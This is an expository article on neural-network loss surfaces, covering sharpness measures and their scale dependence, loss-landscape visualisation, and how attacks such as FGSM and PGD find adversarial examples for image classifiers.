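# Loss surfaces, sharp minima and the fragility of neural networks to small perturbations

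## What are loss surfaces, sharp minima and adversarial examples?

A loss surface is the graph of a neural network's error as a function of the numbers that determine it. The networks discussed here are mostly classifiers, which take an input x, typically an image written as a list of pixel values, and return a probability for each of k classes. The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest probability. The output also depends on the network's weights θ, a list of numbers that training adjusts and that may run to many millions. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the output is for an input x whose correct label is y. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. If that probability is 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and if it is 0.1 the loss is 2.3.

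An example's loss does not always determine whether it is misclassified. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, means the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction must be right. With k classes, a loss above log k (2.30 for ten classes) means the correct class has a probability below 1/k, so another class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between those two values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

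### One formula, two surfaces

The loss L(θ, x, y) can be studied as a function of the weights θ or the input x. The weight-loss surface is the average loss over a fixed dataset as θ varies. The input-loss surface is the loss on a single labelled image as the image varies, with θ and the label held fixed. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) calls these the "weight loss landscape" and "input loss landscape". Training changes θ to find a low point on the weight-loss surface, while an attacker changes the image to find a high point on the input-loss surface.

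A network's loss surface can look quite different over its weights than over its input. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared two networks with the same architecture and roughly 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained one in the ordinary way and the other on deliberately altered images. Both networks sat in wide, flat basins when the loss was plotted over the weights, with no obvious difference between them. But when it was plotted over the input, the image lay in a narrow valley for the ordinary network and on a broad plateau for the other. An attack that could shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0% and the other's to 44.71%. One pair of networks, plotted along a few directions, cannot show that the two surfaces are unrelated in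 general, but it does show that a network can look flat over its weights and have no robustness to such an attack.

Close to any point, a smooth surface is approximately a tilted plane plus a bowl. For a small change δ to the input,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g lists the slope along each input coordinate and points in the direction of steepest rise. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss curves sharply upwards in that direction, and an eigenvalue near zero means it hardly curves. The same expansion holds over the weights, with a small change v to θ in place of δ and a different gradient and Hessian. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and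 colleagues, 2018) proved that for networks built from the common ReLU activation, the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere, and its rank is roughly the number of classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this result implies that the loss curves in only about ten of 3,072 independent directions, and that it curves upwards in those.

At a minimum over the weights, the gradient of the average loss is zero, so curvature alone determines how the average loss responds to a small change in the weights. Training adjusts the weights but not the images, so it does not directly drive the gradient of the loss with respect to each image to zero.

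Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an example that can be checked by hand. The input is a single number, there are two classes, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where β is the only weight that matters. The training set has three points, all at x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best fit assigns class 1 a probability of 2/3, which requires β = log 2. At that value, the derivative of the loss with respect to β is −1/3 for each class-1 point and +2/3 for the class-0 point, so the average is zero although none of the three is. Moving a class-1 point from x = 1 to x = 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232. Nearly all of that comes from the slope of the loss with respect to the input (0.231 times a step of 0.01), and the curvature term contributes only about 0.000005. The loss at this point therefore still changes to first order with the input,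 even though the weights are at an exact global minimum of the training loss.

A large network that fits every training example almost perfectly tends to have small gradients on the individual training images too, but its gradients can be much larger on images it has not seen. For a CIFAR-10 network with 100% training accuracy, Yao and colleagues measured an average input-gradient size of 0.05 on the training images and 20.41 on the test images.

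### Three ways to measure sharpness

Sharpness is the speed at which the average loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum θ*, and low sharpness is flatness. Andriushchenko (2024), in *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning*, describes it as robustness in the parameter space, which is a fair gloss as long as one remembers that the parameters are not the input. Three kinds of measure are in common use. Writing L̄ for the average loss over the data:

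- Worst-case sharpness is the largest value of L̄(θ* + v) − L̄(θ*) over all weight changes v of length at most ρ.
- Average-case sharpness is the mean of the same difference when v is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in every weight.
- Curvature measures take the Hessian of L̄ at θ* and report its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, or its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that, as the radius ρ shrinks, worst-case sharpness at a minimum approaches (ρ²/2)·λ_max and average-case sharpness approaches (ρ²/2)·trace. At very small radii, the two kinds of sharpness are therefore roughly proportional to the two curvature measures.

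Two bowl-shaped losses, each with two weights, a and b, illustrate the differences. The long bowl has the loss ½(100a² + b²), which is steep along a and nearly flat along b. The round bowl has the loss ½(60a² + 60b²).

| | Long bowl | Round bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 60 |
| Trace | 101 | 120 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.60 |

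The long bowl is sharper than the round one by the worst-case measure but less sharp by the average. Whether network A is at a sharper minimum than network B can therefore depend on the measure. The long bowl's average rise slightly exceeds its worst-case rise because ρ means different things in the two rows of the table. It is the maximum length of the perturbation in the worst-case row, but the standard deviation of the noise in each weight in the average row. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight can extend beyond a radius of 0.1, and its typical length is 0.14 with two weights and 100 with a million.

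All of this assumes that we start at the minimum. If we start at a = 0.1, b = 0 in the long bowl instead, the slope is 10 and the worst-case rise within a radius of 0.1 is 1.5, three times the rise from the minimum. Two thirds of that 1.5 comes from the slope. An image is usually at a sloped point like this on its input-loss surface, which is one reason why a measure of curvature alone can miss much of what an attacker exploits.

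Researchers estimate λ_max by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, and worst-case sharpness by gradient ascent on the weights. Gradient ascent can miss the true maximum, so it gives only a lower bound. All three measures also depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting the network's outputs.

### Flat minima before adversarial examples

Interest in flatness is about twenty years older than the question of adversarial robustness. In 1994 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays similarly small. They argued from description length that networks at flat minima should overfit less, because their weights can be written with fewer digits than those at sharp minima, which makes the networks simpler. They fixed a tolerable error,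 measured the size of the box around θ within which the error stayed below it, and trained networks to make that box large. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) credits them as the first to search for flat minima explicitly. In one test they trained on 200 noisy points for which no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks exceeded that floor by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and ten networks trained for flatness exceeded it by at most 0.25. These errors were measured on fresh inputs from the same source, with no adversarial changes.

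Even that original claim is now in doubt. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared modern image and language models and found that sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. In several cases the sharper models did better on unfamiliar data.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made the network output that label while keeping pixel values in their legal range. They succeeded for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label assorted photographs "ostrich" with changes too small to see.

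These changes do far more harm than random noise of similar size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues raised the error of a small network with two hidden layers from 0% to 100% on its training images, with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors. This is again the gap between average and worst case, this time over the input, because random noise is spread over hundreds of directions, most of them harmless.

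Later work usually fixes a perturbation budget ε in advance, which is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. An adversarial example is an input changed within this budget so that the network misclassifies it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. The attack and budget must both be stated, because an attack is only a search for adversarial examples, and a weak search overstates robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws its models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard ensemble of four attacks called AutoAttack. The usual budget there is 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

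Defining robustness in terms of the loss makes it easier to compare with loss surfaces. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) call a network robust at an input if no change within a given radius raises the loss by more than a given tolerance. This definition also covers changes that make the network less confident without changing its answer. A proof about the loss is therefore a proof about predictions only if the tolerance is small enough to keep the correct class ranked first.

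Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current network. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of such examples into the MNIST training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, another standard technique against overfitting. They were measuring ordinary accuracy and not resistance to attack. The method was too slow for wide use at the time, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes, because every example needed its own expensive optimisation. The modern form, which Yao and colleagues write as a min-max problem, is

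minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget.

Adversarial training minimises the robust loss. This loss depends on the weights θ, so it has its own surface over θ, and a network can be at a flat place on the ordinary weight-loss surface and a steep place on the robust one. When a paper on adversarial training reports "sharpness", readers have to check which surface was measured.

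### The claim, strong and weak

Yao and colleagues concluded in 2018 that points with a large Hessian spectrum over the weights have poor robustness to adversarial perturbation. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) treats the claim that flatter minima confer greater robustness as a general observation and bases a training method on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguished a strong hypothesis about sharpness and generalization from a weak one, and a similar distinction is useful for robustness.

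The strong form of the claim is that sharp minima cause adversarial fragility. If so, sharper networks should lose more accuracy under attack, and flattening the minimum, with nothing else changed, should make a network harder to fool. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first prediction by comparing pairs of image classifiers matched for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned, pre-trained network had a worst-case sharpness of 0.133, compared with 0.031 for one trained from scratch, and it survived an average of 1.00 steps of an iterative attack, compared with 3.58. In all eight pairs, the sharper network was more fragile. But the networks in each pair also differed in their training data or pre-training, and either difference could produce both sharpness and fragility without one causing the other.

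In earlier experiments on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues tested softmax classifiers with no hidden layer and a penalty on large weights. Such a model has a convex training objective with a single minimum, so training cannot end up in a sharp minimum when a flat one was available. These classifiers still had adversarial examples, and under the lightest penalty the average distortion was 0.062, about what the deeper network needed. Ending up in the wrong minimum therefore cannot fully explain adversarial examples, though it might still affect how severe the problem is.

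The weak form of the claim is only that flatness limits how fast the loss rises nearby. Walter and colleagues defend a version of it, that flatness implies local but not global robustness, and reject the simpler claim that flat minima make networks more robust. A limit of this kind can show that a network is robust, but not that it is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues made the same point about an upper bound on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds don't imply that any exist. The bounds they list for AlexNet multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to guarantee almost anything. Under the weak form, a network at a sharp minimum may still be robust, and one at a flat minimum is guaranteed to be robust only to perturbations up to a certain size. The usefulness of the weak form depends on whether that size is close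 to a perturbation budget like 8/255.

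## How is a loss surface drawn, and when does the picture mislead?

A network with a million weights has a loss surface over a million dimensions, and a plot can show one or two of them. To draw one, researchers choose a centre θ*, usually the weights at the end of training, and one or two directions in weight space, d and e, each a list of numbers as long as θ* itself. They then compute the average loss

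f(α, β) = L̄(θ* + αd + βe)

at every point of a grid of α and β values and plot it as a surface or a contour map. With one direction, the plot is a curve. Each grid point is a complete network with its own weights, and finding its loss takes a pass through the whole dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, used grids of 51 × 51 points by default, or 2,601 passes. For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, one such plot took them about an hour on four graphics processors.

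The simplest choice of direction is the line through two trained networks, θ and θ′. The point (1 − α)θ + αθ′ is the first network at α = 0 and the second at α = 1, and values of α outside that range extend the line past them. Plotting the loss along this line puts both minima on one axis, so their widths are easy to compare. The other common choice is to draw every entry of d and e at random from a Gaussian distribution. Two random directions in a million dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular (the typical cosine of the angle between them is about 0.0008), so they can serve as the axes of a plane without correction.

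### Batch size, weight decay and apparent sharpness

Researchers have often used line plots to compare networks trained with small and large batches. A batch is the group of examples used to estimate each gradient during training. For *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch ones did worse on test data. A deep convolutional network reached 89.24% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with small batches and 87.26% with large ones. Along the line between the two solutions, the loss had a wide basin around the small-batch network and a narrow one around the large-batch network.

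They also measured the largest rise in loss they could find within a small box around each solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. For the same CIFAR-10 network, this was 8.68% with small batches and 925.32% with large ones. They concluded that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima, and that this is why the resulting networks generalise less well.

Li and colleagues made the same kind of line plot for VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192. The plot again showed a wide small-batch minimum and a sharp large-batch one. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every update, the large-batch minimum looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network had the lower test error in both cases, even when its minimum looked sharper.

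The size of the weights explains this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a pass through them takes 391 updates with batches of 128 and only about six with batches of 8,192. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing during training, so the small-batch network, which makes many more updates, ends up with larger ones. With weight decay, the extra updates shrink the weights instead. A step of fixed length changes small weights proportionally more than large ones, so whichever network has the smaller weights looks sharper. But these networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard variance, so the size of the weights had no effect on what they computed. The line plots mostly showed an irrelevant difference in scale.

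### The same function at different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the problem also occurs without batch normalisation. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by c and dividing those in the next by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. This reparameterisation (a change of weights that leaves the function unchanged) does change the Hessian. Second derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights are divided by c², and those with respect to the next layer's weights are multiplied by c².

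The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = a·b·x. Take a single training point, x = 1 with the target y = 1, and the loss ½(abx − y)². Every pair with ab = 1 fits the point perfectly. At any such pair the Hessian over (a, b) is

[ b²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ]

and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the function does not change. The other eigenvalue is the whole trace, and it depends on where along the curve the network sits.

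| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to b | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Loss after moving x from 1 to 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Both networks compute f(x) = x, so they respond identically to any change in the input. But the second is fifty times as sharp, and the same small change to b raises its loss a hundred times as much.

This matters for the strong claim that sharp minima cause adversarial fragility, because rescaling any robust ReLU network can make its largest curvature arbitrarily high without changing its adversarial examples or robust accuracy. Sharpness measured in the raw weights therefore cannot by itself make a network fragile. Sharpness and fragility might still go together among the networks that people actually train, since training does not pick scales arbitrarily. But the VGG-9 experiment shows that a setting as ordinary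 as weight decay can shift the scale enough to reverse a sharpness comparison.

Rescaling can sharpen the two-weight network without limit, but it can flatten it only until a² + b² reaches its minimum of 2ab, which is 2 here. Some other designs have no such limit. In weight normalisation, a layer stores its weights as a length s and an unscaled vector v. Only the direction of v matters, so lengthening v can make the surface over v arbitrarily flat.

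Other definitions of flatness also fail. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's connected region of low error has infinite volume around every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers, because the region extends without limit along the rescaling curve. This definition therefore makes all such minima equally flat. Worst-case sharpness within a radius ρ fails because rescaling can shrink the first layer to a total length of ρ. Setting that layer to zero is then a permitted change, and it turns the network into a constant function. Dinh and colleagues found no such construction for Keskar and colleagues' version of this measure, which is confined to random 100-dimensional subspaces. On that version, the CIFAR-10 network scored 0.95 when trained with small batches and 25.09 with large ones.

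The point is now widely accepted, and *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes the connection between sharpness and generalisation as "neither universal nor invariant". Dinh and colleagues also applied the same caution to inputs, since rescaling the pixels changes the size of every input gradient. A perturbation budget avoids this problem for inputs by fixing the units, but there is no agreed unit for weights.

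### Measuring steps in units of the weights

The usual reply is to measure each change relative to the weights it changes. For plots, Li and colleagues proposed filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of an ordinary layer. Given a random direction d, they replace the part belonging to filter j of layer i by

d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖.

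Each filter in the direction then has the same length as the corresponding filter in the network, so a step of α = 0.1 changes every filter by a tenth of its length.

When they redrew the VGG-9 minima in this way, most of the difference disappeared. The large-batch minima still looked somewhat sharper and had higher test error, so a weaker form of the finding by Keskar and colleagues survived. The evidence is visual and comes from a few networks, but the ordering by sharpness now agreed with test error, unlike in the unnormalised plots.

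The same method produced two pictures of ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, one with and one without the skip connections that carry signals past groups of layers. The surface is a smooth bowl with the connections and jagged without them. The network with the jagged surface also had the higher test error, 13.31% compared with 5.89%. However, it got 6.49% of its training images wrong, compared with 0.05% for the other, so only the smooth picture is centred on a good fit to the data. Much of the gap in test error may therefore come from a failure to train rather than from poor generalisation.

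Filter normalisation doesn't remove every effect of scale. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden neuron can have its own scaling factor. For example, if an output neuron takes two inputs with weights (1, 1), multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the output filter to (0.1, 1). The filter's length falls only from 1.41 to about 1, so a full step along a typical filter-normalised direction still moves each of its weights by roughly 0.7, which is seven times the size of the first weight. The plot can therefore look sharper even though the network computes the same function.

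Measuring each weight's change relative to that weight's own size solves this. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) defined adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss over all changes v for which the vector of relative changes vᵢ/θᵢ has length at most ρ. If a reparameterisation multiplies a weight by c, it also multiplies the permitted changes to that weight by c, so the same functions stay within reach and adaptive sharpness doesn't change. At a small radius, this amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry H_ij by |θᵢ||θⱼ|. For the two-weight network, the result at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is a matrix of four ones, whose largest eigenvalue is 2.

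Keskar and colleagues had already made each side of their box proportional to |θᵢ| + 1, but the added 1 stops the measure from being invariant to rescaling. At their box size of 0.001, the two-weight network's loss still rises about nine times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Relative sharpness makes a similar correction using the norm of the last layer.

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, took a different route. To compute their Fisher-Rao norm, one multiplies each weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to it, adds up the products, and averages the square of that sum over the data. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no bias terms, they proved that the squared norm equals

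(L + 1)² × the average of (output · derivative of the loss with respect to the output)².

The weights appear here only through the output, so two networks of the same depth that compute the same function have the same norm. If the labels for the two-weight network are its own outputs plus noise of variance 1, the squared norm at x = 1 is 4 for every pair with ab = 1. The squared norm also measures flatness. When the network's own probabilities generate the labels, it equals the average of θᵀHθ, the curvature along the direction of the weights multiplied by their squared length. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) continues this work with a sharpness measure based on the same geometry.

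Invariance removes one source of false differences, but an invariant measure can still fail to predict test performance. Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, and amounts of weight decay and dropout. Adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.636 with the gap between training and test performance, compared with 0.174 for ordinary sharpness. On larger models the advantage disappeared. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, and found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. For 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

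They also point out that adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the classifier's output. If a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its raw output scores by ten makes it more confident, and both its loss and its adaptive sharpness fall towards zero. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every input, so the adversarial examples and the robust accuracy do too. This rescaling is not a reparameterisation, because it changes the probabilities. Comparisons of sharpness with robustness need to correct for it, for example by dividing the scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

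### What a random slice leaves out

Even with the scale corrected, a plane through a million-dimensional surface omits nearly all of it. Let u be a random unit vector with components u₁, …, u_N along the Hessian's eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are λ₁, …, λ_N. The curvature along u is λ₁u₁² + … + λ_N u_N². The squared components add up to 1 and each has the same average, 1/N, so the average curvature along a random direction is the Hessian's trace divided by N.

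Suppose a network's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a million eigenvalues of zero. The average curvature along a random direction is then 0.001, and only about one random direction in 600 has a curvature above 0.01. A different network with a million eigenvalues of 0.001 has the same average, but no direction in which its loss rises quickly. The two networks look almost the same in random slices, although their steepest curvatures differ by a factor of a million. Lengthening the plotted direction doesn't help, because it magnifies the random and the worst-case curvature equally.

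Li and colleagues checked their method by plotting VGG-9's loss along ten random filter-normalised directions, and the ten curves had nearly the same shape. This suggests that the plots show a typical direction well, but ten random directions could all miss a few very steep ones. Trained networks do seem to have such directions. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around their large-batch solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, of around 5% of the dimensions, and was relatively flat in most others. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports wide basins along random directions but an abrupt rise in loss along the worst one. Similarly, random noise added to an input usually raises the loss much less than an adversarial change of the same size.

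Random slices can also misrepresent what kind of point lies at the centre. A saddle point curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, built a test function with a saddle whose 1,800 curvatures were all +1 or −1, a modest majority of them positive. They drew 10,000 random planes through it. The point looked like a saddle in only about 0.5% of them and like a minimum in nearly all the rest.

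Böttcher and Wheeler then examined a trained ResNet-56 with 855,770 weights. Its largest curvature was 5,007.9 and its smallest was −16.4, so training had stopped at a saddle, but the point looked like a minimum in a filter-normalised random plane. Li and colleagues had already warned that a convex-looking plot shows only that positive curvature dominates. In their own convex-looking regions, they found that the negative curvatures were insignificant next to the positive ones. The ResNet-56 result is consistent with this, since its most negative curvature was only 0.3% the size of its largest positive one. For DenseNet-121, a larger network, Böttcher and Wheeler found curvatures of 1,937.5 and −109.1, a ratio of nearly 6%. Moving along the downward direction reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its original value, but the test loss there was large, so the network was no better.

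### Slices along chosen directions

As a remedy, Böttcher and Wheeler plot the loss along the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues. Software can find these without storing the full Hessian, which for ResNet-56 would have more than 700 billion entries. The resulting plots show the steepest rise and the steepest fall near the centre, but they are still sensitive to scale. In the two-weight network, the steepest direction is proportional to (b, a) and the curvature along it is a² + b², so the plot shows a curvature of 2 for one version of the function and 100.01 for the other. A fair comparison of worst-case sharpness needs both a steep direction and a correction for scale, as in adaptive sharpness.

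Plotting the path that training takes through weight space also requires choosing directions. Li and colleagues found that a random plane captured almost none of the movement, so they used the two directions along which the differences between the final weights and those saved after each pass through the data varied most. These two directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation. But the points on such a path do not lie exactly in the plane, and *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cautions that the true loss at a point may differ from the loss plotted at its projection. The plotted path can therefore appear to cross a ridge of high loss that training did not cross.

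More recent tools can use more than two directions. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that samples the loss along the top two to five eigenvectors of the Hessian. A five-dimensional surface can't be drawn directly, so the package summarises it as a merge tree. If water rose over the sampled surface, a pool would form at each low point, and neighbouring pools would join when the water reached the saddle between them. The tree records the height at which each pool forms and the height at which it joins another. In some models for predicting chemical reactions, basins that looked separate in three dimensions were parts of one connected valley in five, so the barriers between them were artefacts of the projection.

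The package also reduces the tree to one number, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD). For each minimum, it takes the height from the minimum up to its saddle, divides by the full range of the loss, and weights the result by the share of grid points in that basin. It then averages over all the minima. A low value means a smooth surface with shallow, connected basins. Roughness in this sense is separate from sharpness, and the two can move in opposite directions. In one training run of a BERT model, between steps 20,000 and 40,000, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, rose from 534 to 5,413 while SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065. The model had moved into a steeper basin on a simpler surface.

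The evidence for SMAD is still thin. Removing the skip connections from a 20-layer ResNet raised the average SMAD about fortyfold, but for the networks without them, the spread across random seeds was larger than the average. SMAD's correlation of 0.93 with error on unfamiliar chemical data comes from six models. The case studies concern training and generalisation, and none involves attacks on a network's inputs. Computing time also limits the method. On one graphics processor, a two-dimensional surface took 73 seconds and a three-dimensional one took 927. With 11 points along each axis, two directions require 121 evaluations of the network and five require 161,051.

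## How does probing the loss around an input find adversarial examples?

To draw the loss around an input, researchers keep the weights fixed and move the image instead. With two directions s and r in pixel space, the height of the plot at the point (i, j) is

V(i, j) = L(θ, x + i·s + j·r, y).

Each grid point requires one forward pass on one image. A 51 × 51 grid therefore requires 2,601 forward passes, about a twentieth of the number in one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, so it takes far less computation than a weight plot of the same size.

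A common choice for the first axis is s = sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and sign replaces each entry by +1 or −1. The second axis can be a random list of +1s and −1s. If one unit on the plot is 1/255, eight units along either axis change every pixel value by 8/255, so the axes are comparable without normalisation. Moving i units along the first axis and j along the second changes some pixel values by |i| + |j| units and the rest by less, so the points within a budget of 8/255 form a diamond whose corners are eight units from the centre. Any point inside the diamond where the prediction is wrong is an adversarial example. If there is no such point, there may still be adversarial examples within the budget outside this plane.

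Some researchers colour each point by the predicted class instead of plotting the loss, and call the result a church window plot. Usually one axis is an adversarial direction and the other is perpendicular to it. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), which applies the method to galaxy images, warns that these plots are hard to compare between images when each axis is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

### One step or many

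The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) goes straight to the corner of the diamond:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g).

If the loss were exactly linear, changing pixel i by δᵢ would raise it by gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel. When each pixel can change by at most ε, the total rise is largest if every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this one-step method and tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the nearly black-and-white digits readable. A softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

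Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. For a per-pixel budget, Π clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget.

An example with two pixels shows why recomputing the gradient can matter. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the pixels in units of the budget, so that each must stay between −1 and 1, and suppose the loss rises by δ₁ − 0.2δ₂ + δ₁δ₂. At the centre the gradient is (1, −0.2), so FGSM jumps to (1, −1), where the rise is only 0.2. PGD with steps of 0.25 per pixel, started from the centre for simplicity, first moves to (0.25, −0.25). The slope along δ₂ is positive there, so PGD starts increasing δ₂ and moves through (0.5, 0) and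 (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0.5). The projection then keeps δ₁ at 1 while δ₂ grows, and the attack reaches (1, 1) after six steps, where the rise is 1.8.

A real input-loss surface has thousands of dimensions and many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. But the maxima were far apart, at angles of nearly 90° to one another. The loss dipped along the line between two of them but stayed well above its value at a random point within the perturbation budget.

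So an attacker doesn't need to find one particular peak. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does. Their restarts can't rule out an isolated higher peak, and all gradient attacks can fail if the gradients are uninformative.

### Why noise does so little

The difference between a random direction and a chosen one already appears in a linear model. Take a score w·x with 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, and let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each input by 8/255 with the sign of its weight makes all the contributions add up:

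3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

Both changes move every input by the same amount, but the one with chosen signs has about 55 times the effect. Suppose a positive score means the correct class and the score is 0.8. Random signs would nearly always leave it between 0.76 and 0.84, while the chosen signs would push it down to −0.16 and change the answer. The ratio between the two effects is √n for n inputs, so it grows with the size of the image and reaches about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

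*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used this argument to claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear, and rejected earlier explanations that attributed the fragility to extreme non-linearity. The argument also explains why training on random noise gave little protection. Two MNIST networks trained with noise of up to 0.25 per pixel misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise.

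Noise does sometimes cause errors, though, and the error rate gives some indication of how near the adversarial examples are. If a linear model misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation σ in each pixel, the nearest error is at a distance of −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, but for an image with 3,072 input values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far.

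They then measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using PGD to search for the nearest error, and most images fell close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. These copies were typically at a distance of about 31 from the original. The linear formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

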